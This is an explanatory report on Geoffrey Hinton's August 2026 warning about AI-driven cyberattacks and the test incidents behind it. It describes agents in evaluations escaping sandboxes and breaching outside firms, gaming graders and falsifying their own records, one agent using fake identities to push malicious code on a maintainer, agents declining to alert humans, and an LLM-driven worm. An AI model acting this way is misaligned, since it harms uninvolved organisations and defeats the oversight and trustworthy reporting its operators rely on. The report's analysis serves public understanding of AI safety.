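# Geoffrey Hinton's August 2026 forecast of more AI-driven cyberattacks and his distrust of AI companies' assurances

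## What Hinton said in Las Vegas and why it drew attention

Geoffrey Hinton is a computer scientist, a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto and one of the people whose research made modern artificial intelligence possible. On Wednesday 5 August 2026, at the Ai4 business conference in Las Vegas, he said he expects more cyberattacks that use AI or that AI systems carry out themselves. He also said the public should not simply trust AI companies when they say their systems will stay under control, because those companies have a financial interest in the matter. In the two weeks before he spoke, AI companies had begun to disclose that systems they were testing had broken into the computers of outside organisations, and the press treated his remarks as a comment on that news.

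Hinton studies artificial neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Engineers feed a network examples instead of writing rules for it, and an algorithm alters the connections slightly each time until the answers come out right. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are very large neural networks. Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks and, as the Las Vegas Review-Journal noted in *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*, for creating the Boltzmann machine, an early network that learns to pick out characteristic features in data.

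Hinton left Google in 2023, ten years after selling it his company DNNresearch. Rogelberg (2026) writes in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* that Hinton wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI and feared that nobody could keep "bad actors" from using it. He has since put the chance that AI eventually wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Newspapers usually call him the "godfather of AI".

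### The occasion and the record of it

Tech Observer's *Ai4 2026 Announces Keynote Speakers Including Hinton, Li and Ng* (2026) describes Ai4 as an annual conference about using AI in companies. The 2026 conference ran from 4 to 6 August at The Venetian. The organiser, Ai4 (2026), reported in its closing press release that there were more than 12,000 attendees, up from 8,000 the year before, and 225 accredited journalists, more than twice the previous number. With so many attendees and journalists there, anything Hinton said was likely to be widely reported.

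Hinton spoke on a keynote panel, "The Architects of Intelligence", with Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng. Yun-Hee Kim of The Washington Post moderated. Li, a Stanford professor who runs the start-up World Labs, created ImageNet, the image collection that researchers used to teach computers to recognise objects. Ng co-founded the online-course company Coursera and is usually introduced as the former head of Google Brain, Google's early neural-network group. WAV Group's *AI Legends* (2026), an attendee's account written for the property trade, reports that Hinton disputed this on stage and that the two men argued for some minutes about who had led the group and when. The panel also discussed jobs, schools, regulation and the free release of AI models. Li and Ng accepted that AI brings security risks but said people discuss them with too much alarm. Hinton took questions at a press conference the same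 day.

Some machine-written summaries wrongly put the speech on 12 August in San Francisco. 12 August is the date of Hinton's 2025 Ai4 appearance, which was also in Las Vegas, at the MGM Grand. San Francisco may come from a caption in CNN's article, under a photo of Li at a different conference there in April.

That CNN article, *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026), is the main source for both claims. It is the only first-hand account in which Hinton anticipates "lots of nasty cyberattacks" and says that companies investing in AI have a "vested interest" in telling people it won't go rogue. Egan reports that Hinton made the first remark on the panel. He doesn't say where Hinton made the second, but it comes right after a sentence that two other reporters also quoted from the panel, so Hinton probably made both remarks there.

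The other accounts support the substance. Buntz (2026) reports in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* that Hinton called the recent incidents "scary" and doubted the industry's arguments against regulation. WAV Group reports his warning that AI systems are learning to find new weaknesses as they move from one computer to the next. But the accounts vary a good deal in how much weight they give to security. The Current's *AI pioneers are split on the technology’s risk to jobs* leads with employment and never mentions cyberattacks. Kenneth Washington's short recap doesn't mention them either, though it records Hinton's worry that future systems could get round their creators' safeguards. The forecast that made the headlines seems to have been a modest part of a long conversation.

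No public recording or transcript has come to light. A recording may well be available to holders of Ai4's virtual pass, which included a year's access to its video portal, and the organiser had put its 2024 talks online, including one by Hinton. Without a recording, his exact wording is slightly uncertain. Egan, Buntz and The Current all quote the sentence in which Hinton said that people had better worry now, but each words it differently. Those differences are trivial, but similar inaccuracies could affect the two remarks that only Egan reports.

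### The terms

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that takes many steps towards a goal without a human instruction at each one, whereas an ordinary chatbot answers a question and stops. An agent told to find out why a website is slow might read the server's logs, change some code, measure the loading time and try again, for hours, without anyone approving each step. WAV Group asks what happens if the system picks a route its user never intended.

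A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so models drop out of the category as better ones appear. In the summer of 2026, the category included the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic but no longer included OpenAI's GPT-4, which had led the field in 2023.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the connection strengths a network has after training, also called weights) anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. Meta's Llama models are an example. A hospital can run one on its own machines so that no patient's record leaves the building, but a criminal can also run it without any company monitoring its use. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues against treating release as all or nothing, and proposes tiers of release that depend on the safety a developer can demonstrate and on the risks in context. The choice matters here because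 a company can restrict or cut off a model that it runs on its own servers, but cannot recall one that thousands of people have already copied.

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting other systems. Analysts often study a computer virus by running it on a spare machine with no internet connection. The isolation depends on correct setup. If someone leaves a network connection open by mistake, the program can use it to reach other systems.

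Developers and government testers use sandboxes for cyber evaluations, which test how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. A tester might hide a file on a deliberately weak server and ask an agent to fetch it. Testers often switch off some safeguards, because they learn little about a model's abilities if it refuses to attack anything.

Some of the flaws at stake are zero-days, which are software flaws that are unknown to the people responsible for fixing them and so have no patch. If a messaging app has a bug its maker has never noticed, a user who installs every update on the day it appears is still exposed. An attacker who can discover such flaws does not need victims who neglected their updates.

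Safeguards are measures that prevent or limit harmful behaviour by a model. They include training a chatbot to refuse requests for ransomware, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring, isolation and limits on access. A company can have strong safeguards of one kind and weak ones of another. For example, good filters on a public chatbot do nothing to secure a badly isolated test.

### People misusing AI, and AI acting without direction

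Coverage of the speech often treated two different threats as one. The first is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm. The second is what Hinton and the press call rogue AI, in which an AI takes harmful actions that no human directed. A rogue AI need not be malicious or aware. For example, an agent has gone rogue in this sense if its user asks it to free up disk space and it deletes a colleague's only copy of a manuscript.

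In an interview with Rogelberg that Fortune first ran in August 2025, Hinton drew "a big distinction between two different kinds of risk". He said the misuse of AI by bad actors was "already here", in fake videos and cyberattacks, and called this very different from AI itself becoming the bad actor. Rogelberg gives an example of such misuse from November 2025, when Anthropic said it had disrupted a campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in an attempt to get into about 30 companies, financial institutions and government agencies. People had chosen the campaign's purpose, although Claude Code did most of the work.

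A company can counter misuse by blocking dangerous requests, closing accounts and restricting its strongest models to customers it has checked, and the police can look for the culprits. None of that helps when the user is honest, or is the company's own test team, and the agent does something nobody asked for. Defending against that depends on how the developer trains the model, how well the sandbox holds, what permissions the agent has and whether anyone is watching it.

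In the words Egan quotes, Hinton doesn't say who or what will carry out the attacks he forecasts. Egan introduces the forecast as a prediction about rogue AI hackers, and WAV Group reports that Hinton listed devastating attacks by rogue AI as part of one possible future. But his reasoning, that attackers have an easier task than defenders, applies just as well to a criminal gang with an AI tool. His claim about companies is narrower. He told his audience to distrust the assurance that AI won't go rogue, along with another that it won't cause mass unemployment. On misuse, at least one of the companies had been publishing bad news about its own product, as the November 2025 disclosure shows.

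Some cases involve both misuse and unintended behavior by the AI. At the panel, according to Buntz, Hinton brought up University of Toronto research on a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. This worm uses language models to look for new flaws as it spreads. Releasing such a worm would be misuse, but it might then do things that the person who released it neither chose nor foresaw.

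### A fortnight of disclosures

Four announcements came shortly before the speech or on the same day. Those from the companies each involved an AI agent that got out of a test and into someone else's systems.

- 21 July: OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed an incident involving the AI start-up Hugging Face.
- 30 July: Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, disclosed incidents involving three organisations.
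- 4 August: the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, published findings about an Anthropic model.
- 5 August: Meta disclosed an incident of its own, on the day of Hinton's panel.

People were already arguing about the first of these before Las Vegas. In *At NCSL, Geoffrey Hinton Warns State Lawmakers*, Hendrix (2026) points readers to the legal scholar Keith Porcaro, who wanted the law to treat advanced AI like dynamite blasting, with liability for any harm regardless of the precautions taken. Hendrix also points to a call by J.B. Branch of the campaign group Public Citizen for Congress to investigate. The same newsletter describes Hinton defending AI regulation to a packed ballroom at the annual gathering of state legislators in Chicago, the week before Ai4.

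Hinton had been giving versions of this warning for years, so the attention in August owed a lot to timing. At Ai4 in 2025 he had told the audience that machines would become smarter than people and that developers needed to make them care about humans. He had also told Rogelberg that short-term profit was driving the companies' research. In 2026, unlike a year earlier, he could point to recent incidents that AI companies had themselves made public. The Chinese financial newswire 财联社 made this connection explicitly in *“AI教父”拉响警报* (2026). Its headline says that humans may be unable to defeat the next generation of AI models, and the article said that evidence for his predictions had begun to appear.

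Headlines went further than Hinton's quoted remarks. IBTimes UK's *'We Can't Outthink Them'* (2026) reported that Hinton had warned that the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta incidents signalled a "rogue AI" era. In the remarks Egan and Buntz quote, he names none of the three companies in connection with the incidents, and Buntz's summary of the disclosures mentions only OpenAI and Anthropic. It is unclear whether Hinton had heard about Meta's case when he went on stage.

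## The test incidents Hinton was reacting to

All four incidents began with a version of capture the flag, a cyber evaluation in which the agent has to break into a defended machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The agents attacked real organisations while looking for a flag, though none of the testers had told them to.

Much of the detail came out only after Hinton had spoken. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers described their agents' unauthorised message board on the Wednesday of his panel, and the fullest independent account appeared three weeks later. Hinton was probably relying on the companies' first summaries when he called the incidents "somewhat scary" (quoted in Egan).

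### OpenAI and Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a set of 898 capture-the-flag tasks. In each one, an agent gets a program with a known security flaw and must reach the flag by exploiting only that flaw. OpenAI ran the tasks with its usual filters off, in a sandbox without direct internet access. Agents could still install software from an internal package store, and they used it to get out of the sandbox.

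OpenAI traces the incidents to training runs in May. On 8 May an agent had a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on Google Drive files the agent couldn't open. The agent tried to get online by breaking into the package store and failed, but it left a file behind. On 12 May another agent, which lacked a database file, left a note in the store asking any agent that had the file to upload it. The next day other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the store, partly by using information from the board.

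The same thing happened on a larger scale when OpenAI ran ExploitGym. On 26 June agents took administrator control of the store, and on 4 July the volume of their activity crashed it. OpenAI took the store offline, fixed the vulnerability and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, before its security leaders understood that the agents were communicating. On 8 July agents set up a new board and got back onto the internet through a different zero-day.

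The best evidence on what the agents were doing is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale.

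The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One with a large computing budget handed out hundreds of assignments. Others introduced personal mailboxes and a way to veto risky steps. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, the group adopted digital signatures.

Most of this effort was unnecessary. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary under the same title that within four hours agents had a cheat that could produce the correct flag for any ExploitGym task. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had. Instead they spent days on ways to get past the check, including ways to falsify the record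 of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contain falsified entries, all of them small tests as far as METR could tell.

That search led agents to attack Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. They hoped to find clues there about how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the public web and posted them on the board. The next morning the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose files, and by the afternoon another agent was running its own commands on the servers. About 700 agents joined the attack.

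OpenAI found that agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They went from one compromised program to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, and copied four private code repositories and some private data. They also used a customer's account at a second company, which OpenAI does not name. They broke into a customer's application hosted by the cloud provider Modal, but did not breach Modal's own platform. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis.

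Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It locked the agents out on 13 July and announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether its data was safe. On 19 July an alarm in OpenAI's research network led its staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents had by then taken over part of that network as well. On 20 July the two companies compared their findings and realized they were looking at the same stolen credentials. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July.

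### Anthropic's three organisations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its own tests on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had found three incidents by the next. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six involved the same organisation.

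All six runs used test environments from Irregular, a company that builds and runs security evaluations for AI developers. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models got in through ordinary weaknesses such as poor passwords and needed no zero-days.

The most serious case involved Claude Opus 4.7. Irregular had invented a company for Claude to attack, but its name matched a real company's web address. In four runs, Claude had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and broke in. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, Claude eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real but carried on.

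Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers download Python code, believing that its fictional target would install it. It needed an email address to open an account there, and its efforts to get one included trying to raise money for a phone number. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. Claude obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. Early in the run, Claude had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which it took as proof that the scenario was staged.

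The third model, an unreleased research model, couldn't reach its fictional target. It scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. Later in the run, it identified the company as real and unrelated to the exercise, and stopped without being prompted.

None of the three organisations had contacted Anthropic, and the two it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. One incident had occurred as early as April. There may therefore be other cases that are not yet known, and a wider search did find one. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had got into outside systems in January, but Anthropic discovered this only in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

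### Meta

Meta's case is the least documented. On 5 August a Meta spokesperson confirmed to reporters that one of the company's models had hacked another company during a security test. In the statement, which the programmer Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, the spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" that had "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet". The model then exploited a vulnerability in the other company's systems "in a manner similar to previously-reported instances".

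US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), who wrote to Mark Zuckerberg two days later, identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and the test as a capture-the-flag exercise, but describes the victim only as an undisclosed third party. The OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) adds that the model modified the victim's systems, but it is a machine-written summary of news coverage, so this detail needs better support. Ticong (2026) reports in *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* that Meta told the BBC it was investigating and would publish more once it had the facts.

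Meta's phrase about similar instances obscures an important difference between the incidents. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) groups Meta's case with Anthropic's as a configuration error and separates both from OpenAI's, in which the agents themselves broke through to the internet. That grouping is right on the facts Meta has given. Without transcripts, nobody outside Meta and Irregular can tell whether the model's reasoning showed any sign that it thought its target was real.

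### The AI Security Institute

The fourth case happened at AISI, a government laboratory. In late July it was comparing two simulated computer networks in 122 runs with seven models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, since a human attacker would have it too. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that conceals where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour.

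AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions outside the bounds of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them across its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol took two across its 35, so the number of runs doesn't explain the gap. But most of the 19 actions come from one long episode involving a single Mythos 5 agent, so they are poor evidence of how often either model behaves like this.

That agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project, which volunteers maintain and anyone can use. It researched the people who ran the project, invented several online identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept its code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent files to real people, hoping they or their AI coding assistants would run them. It left messages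 on GitHub, which hosts the project, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who received a suspicious file opened it in an isolated environment. AISI knows of no real-world harm, but it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

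The agent seems to have chosen its victims because of coincidental word matches. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, drawing on AISI's technical paper, explains that the agent could not find a way into the simulated network and searched GitHub for names connected with the network. One project's name contained a keyword from the test. Activity around that project led the agent to a second developer, whose email address shared a term with the simulated network's records. The agent concluded that both developers were part of the exercise.

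### The causes compared

Only OpenAI's models escaped their sandboxes, though Egan writes that Anthropic's did too. The four cases differ most in how the agents got online and in what the testers had told them.

| Case | How the agents got online | What the testers had told them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke out through unknown flaws in the package store | Use only the specified flaw |
| Anthropic | Irregular's environment was online by mistake | This is a simulation with no internet |
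| Meta | Irregular's environment was online by mistake | Meta's statement does not cover this |
| AISI | AISI gave them access on purpose | Nothing against deceiving people or misusing the connection |

OpenAI has also had a case of the second type. Hexnode, a software vendor, describes a separate test in which an OpenAI model reached the open internet because of a configuration error at Irregular. OpenAI said the model had not broken containment.

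Internet access let the agents reach strangers' servers, and in at least three of the four cases they attacked partly because they were stuck. In two of Anthropic's first three incidents, its models turned to outside systems after failing to reach the simulated ones. AISI found that a mistake in some of its prompts had led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules.

The evidence is strongest for OpenAI. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. On these figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

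Some of the 198 tasks may be very hard rather than impossible. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. That is more than the share OpenAI's models never solved, so either the estimate is too high or models have passed some of those tasks in unintended ways. The effect of difficulty is also hard to separate from that of time. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked, and an agent with an unsolvable task keeps working until its budget runs out.

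Difficulty can't be the whole explanation either. In some of AISI's runs, the agent went outside the test even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. And most people given an impossible exam question don't steal the answers. A fuller explanation has to include how developers train these models.

Much of that training is reinforcement learning. An agent attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes whatever the agent did in high-scoring attempts more likely in future. The grader usually checks only the result, so an agent can earn a high score in a way the designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Training then makes that behavior more likely too.

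When OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved, it found examples of agents being rewarded for getting around restrictions. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to access the original, copied it and received full reward. Another had to publish a post that showed a particular time, but the website had no setting for the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine, used them to change the time, and was also rewarded. This kind of probing became more frequent over one of the research model's training runs. OpenAI had also trained that model to be persistent and to work well with other agents, and some agents had learned in training to leave each other messages through channels nobody had provided.

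The July incident therefore looks less exceptional than OpenAI's report suggests in calling it "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The combination was unusual, but the same report shows that the behaviors behind it had been growing in training for weeks.

OpenAI and METR disagree somewhat about what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to steal. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack. The model classified about 60 as mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and about 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR did not have time to check the classification closely, and many agents had both aims. Either way, the agents were reward hacking, since they were trying to pass without doing the task as set.

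Anthropic explains its own incidents differently, as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning a fault in the test set-up more than in the model's values. Claude had instructions to attack, no limits on where to look and a false assurance that nothing was real. This is a reasonable account of much of what happened, but it works less well for the runs in which Opus 4.7 recognised a real company's systems and continued. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5's efforts to publish its package fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed.

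### The dispute over the word "rogue"

OpenAI's agents clearly went rogue in the sense Hinton and the press use, because no human directed the harm they did. So did the agents in AISI's test, although AISI had given them the means to do harm. Anthropic's models are a more doubtful case, because a human had directed them to attack something and they attacked the wrong target. Meta has released too little information to judge its case.

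The argument is mostly about the word's further suggestion that the machine understands it is breaking the rules and has purposes of its own. Hinton leaned towards that reading at his press conference, where he predicted that AI systems would have "more and more complex intentions".

Ben Goertzel, the founder of the AI company SingularityNET, gave Egan the opposite view at the same conference. "These models are not evil. They're amoral," he said of the OpenAI and Anthropic agents. He thought they had only been trying to complete their goals and said, "They didn't know they're cheating."

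The transcripts quoted in METR's report, published three weeks later, contradict that last remark, at least for OpenAI's agents. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was a legitimate part of the task. The agents' long effort to disguise how they had obtained their flags makes little sense unless they somehow represented the difference between permitted and forbidden solutions.

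"Know" here means only that the agent wrote the point down and acted consistently with it. This doesn't imply awareness, and a model's written reasoning is not a perfect record of what drives its behaviour. But this is the sense that matters for safety, because explaining a limit will not by itself stop an agent that can state the limit and then cross it.

METR's inquiry also had serious weaknesses. The investigators could not run the research model. They had far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search and summarise it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected that this method would fail catastrophically if the models were scheming together. METR concedes that it could not have ruled out deception by its AI assistants. It found that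 they tended to side with the agents whose transcripts they were reading. This bias would make the agents look better than they were, so it does not help Goertzel's case. The passages in which agents acknowledge the limits of their task are also short enough for a person to check.

Goertzel's claim about goals is better supported. None of the four cases shows an agent trying to seize power or harm people for its own sake. AISI and Anthropic both say their agents were trying to finish their assigned tasks, and OpenAI's agents were trying to get a passing score. But "just trying to complete their goals" oversimplifies what happened on the message board. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn something about the scorer. One decided to run an experiment that, if it didn't work, would almost certainly make it fail its own task. Another agent had told it to go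 ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Its operators had not given it the goal of helping other agents, which may have come from OpenAI's training in teamwork, though METR did not investigate this.

AISI is more cautious about its own agent than the headlines were. It calls the evidence mixed and can't say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. Its technical paper, quoted in another post by Willison (2026), describes the targets as "what were, in practice, real people and organisations", which leaves open what the agent took them to be.

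The coincidences of names support the innocent reading. So does the final version of the malicious code, which Chaos Labs reports relied on an address inside the simulated network. This suggests that the agent was still aiming at its assigned target. The deception fits either reading. An agent that cleans up its posts when someone becomes suspicious may be hiding a real offence from a real person, or it may think it is in an exercise where it is allowed to fool a fictional maintainer.

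It made no difference to the maintainer. An agent that can't tell a real stranger from a character in an exercise is dangerous even if it has no harmful intent. Anthropic similarly concludes from its own cases that whether a model's action is harmful can depend on how well the model understands its situation.

*UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, a note from the analyst firm Constellation Research, puts the responsibility on the testers. It argues that models "don't necessarily go rogue on their own" but are easy enough to set up to run an attack. This is a fair comment on AISI's test, with its open connection and missing rules, but much less persuasive about OpenAI's, where the sandbox was supposed to be closed and the instructions allowed only one method.

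OpenAI's incident is very unlikely to have been a publicity stunt, although a company that announces that its model has broken out of a sandbox is also telling customers how capable the model is. Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion, contacted the FBI and told the public before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. AISI has no model to sell, and it published an unflattering account of its own test. Companies can still benefit from how they describe an incident, but Anthropic played down its models' skill, stressing that they had used basic techniques.

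Another difficulty with the word "amoral" is that some agents did object. One of OpenAI's agents saw what another was doing to Hugging Face, called it malicious activity in its reasoning and decided to keep away. A second had gained the ability to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but didn't use it because of the ethical risk, although it kept using stolen credentials. Two others were using a system that agents had broken into when one of them suggested on the message board that it email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. The other vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people, and the first complied.

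These scruples rarely changed what the agents did. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined it. METR searched every transcript for agents that thought of alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. One considered reporting the exposed credentials but decided that this was not its task.

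## Hinton's case that AI-driven attacks will increase

"I anticipate there will be lots of nasty cyberattacks," Hinton told the audience at Ai4, according to Egan. He immediately added that "the future is very uncertain". He also said that "nobody really has a clue" what AI will be like in ten years.

Hinton gave no number or date for his forecast and didn't define an AI-driven attack. The missing definition matters most, because if using a chatbot to write a convincing email is enough to make an attack AI-driven, the forecast had already come true when he made it. The forecast is a real prediction if the term covers only attacks in which an AI system finds its own way into a network, since the public record held only a handful of examples in August 2026. Hinton also didn't say whether he expected more attacks in total. If gangs that already attack hospitals switch to AI tools, AI-driven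 attacks will increase even if the total doesn't.

Three months later he made a more testable claim in an interview with the Guardian. Booth (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, reports that he warned of a large-scale incident this year or next, such as a temporary blackout of power or financial systems. Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*, quotes him as saying, "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl." He meant an attack on the energy supply, rather than a nuclear accident, in which an AI acting alone or directed by bad actors causes "a massive brownout".

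The November version has a deadline, the end of 2027, and describes an event that people would recognise, but it is a different claim. A hundred ransomware attacks would support the August forecast but not the November one, and Hinton could still have been right in August if the power stays on through 2027.

### How his warnings changed

In May 2023, just after leaving Google, Hinton warned about bad actors in general. Fortune (2023) reports that he described to the BBC a "nightmare scenario" in which people use chatbots such as ChatGPT to seek power. That October he told 60 Minutes that AI systems "will be able to manipulate people", having learned from every novel ever written and all the books by Machiavelli. Fortune (2024), which quotes the interview, also describes his scenario of AI systems that write code to alter their own learning and hide from humans. He was already warning about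 rogue AI, but not about attacks on other people's computers.

Hinton also worried about AI agents. In a CBS interview covered by Fortune, he said AI had developed faster than he expected and that he found the acceleration of agents particularly scary. By August 2025, he was telling Rogelberg that cyberattacks were an existing form of AI misuse.

Even so, cyberattacks were not central to Hinton's message until the summer of 2026. *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces his warnings over three years, from bad actors and loss of control to mass unemployment and then to the kind of "beings" that companies are creating. The article, published two months before Ai4, doesn't mention cyberattacks. Landymore links his later emphasis on them to the hacking incidents.

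Hinton made his August forecast after the incidents, so they are a reason for it but not a confirmation of it. They more plausibly confirm part of his 2023 scenario, because OpenAI's agents looked for ways to falsify the record of what they had done.

### The argument

Hinton gave his reasons in separate remarks during August and September 2026. Put together, they make an argument with four steps.

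1. AI systems are becoming more capable, and as they do, they form more complex intentions and get better at escaping control (rogue AI).
2. An agent with a goal derives subgoals that nobody asked for (rogue AI).
3. People will not be able to contain such systems just by outthinking them (rogue AI).
4. Bad actors gain the use of the same abilities (misuse).

Hinton's point about bad actors would support the forecast even if everything he says about rogue AI were wrong. Critics tend to object to his language about intentions and beings. Lichtenberg quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who replied that researchers are making "interactive fiction" trained to predict the language of real beings. Lichtenberg comments that if Hinton is wrong about this, much of the urgency disappears. That may be true of Hinton's extinction warnings, but it isn't true of cyberattacks, because a program that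 only predicts text can still break into a server if someone connects it to the right tools.

Hinton expects AI systems to become more capable partly for a technical reason. At a summit in New York in May 2026, he compared language models with AlphaGo, a program that began by imitating expert Go players and far surpassed them once it generated its own training data. He argued that a language model can reason from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another of them. The contradiction then serves as a training signal, so the model can improve without much new data.

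A subgoal is an intermediate aim that helps with a larger one. Someone who wants to fly to Lisbon, for example, acquires the subgoal of finding their passport. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) summarises how Hinton described the danger to The Atlantic in September. If someone asked an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, a moderately intelligent agent would conclude that the best method is to get rid of people. A "really smart" one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide because they wanted a better world to live in, and that they probably didn't mean for it to get rid of them.

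This example seems to conflict with the claim that smarter systems are harder to control. Hinton answers that an AI must care about people's well-being as well as understand their wishes, and that today's systems don't care. "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them," he said. The OpenAI incident supports his point, since some agents wrote that their instructions covered only the target server and attacked Hugging Face anyway.

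More intelligent agents might still carry out fewer attacks by mistake. Claude published its malicious package partly because it mistook the real internet for a staged scenario, and a more perceptive model would make that error less often. But more intelligent agents might also carry out more attacks knowingly, and Hinton's remarks don't settle which effect would be larger.

Hinton gave the Hugging Face attack as a real example. According to Ma, he also said that the agents had conspired to deceive human researchers. That claim is somewhat stronger than METR's finding that the agents were mainly trying to get past an automated check.

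Hinton sees self-preservation as another likely subgoal, because a switched-off AI can't finish its task. Ma adds that AI systems have tried to blackmail a researcher who threatened their task, but doesn't say which systems or whether the situation was real.

Hinton also told The Atlantic that a superintelligent AI would often take control away from people "because that's the way to get stuff done". In *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), he says there is a "significant chance" that AI exterminates humanity, and that the danger arises if it comes to see people as an obstacle. His forecast about cyberattacks requires only that an agent is stuck on a task, has a network connection and comes across a system whose contents would help.

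Hinton told reporters at Ai4 that he didn't believe people could keep control of AI systems more intelligent than themselves "in the simple way of just outthinking them so they can't escape". But in three of the summer's four incidents, the models didn't have to outthink anyone to reach the internet, because their test machines were already online. Agents can escape well before they reach the level of intelligence he describes, so his forecast about containment is easier to support than the reason he gives for it.

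Hinton has said less about how misuse will grow. Ma reports that he gave the example of Vladimir Putin, who could give an AI harmful goals. He relied mainly on a study from his own university for evidence on misuse.

### The University of Toronto worm

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm that uses a language model to plan its attacks. Hinton did not co-write the paper. Earlier worms carried a fixed set of attacks. WannaCry, which encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017 and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, could not infect a machine with the right patch. The Toronto worm examines each machine, identifies likely weaknesses and writes an attack to exploit them. If that attack fails, it tries another. Once an attack succeeds, the worm copies itself to the machine and repeats the process from there.

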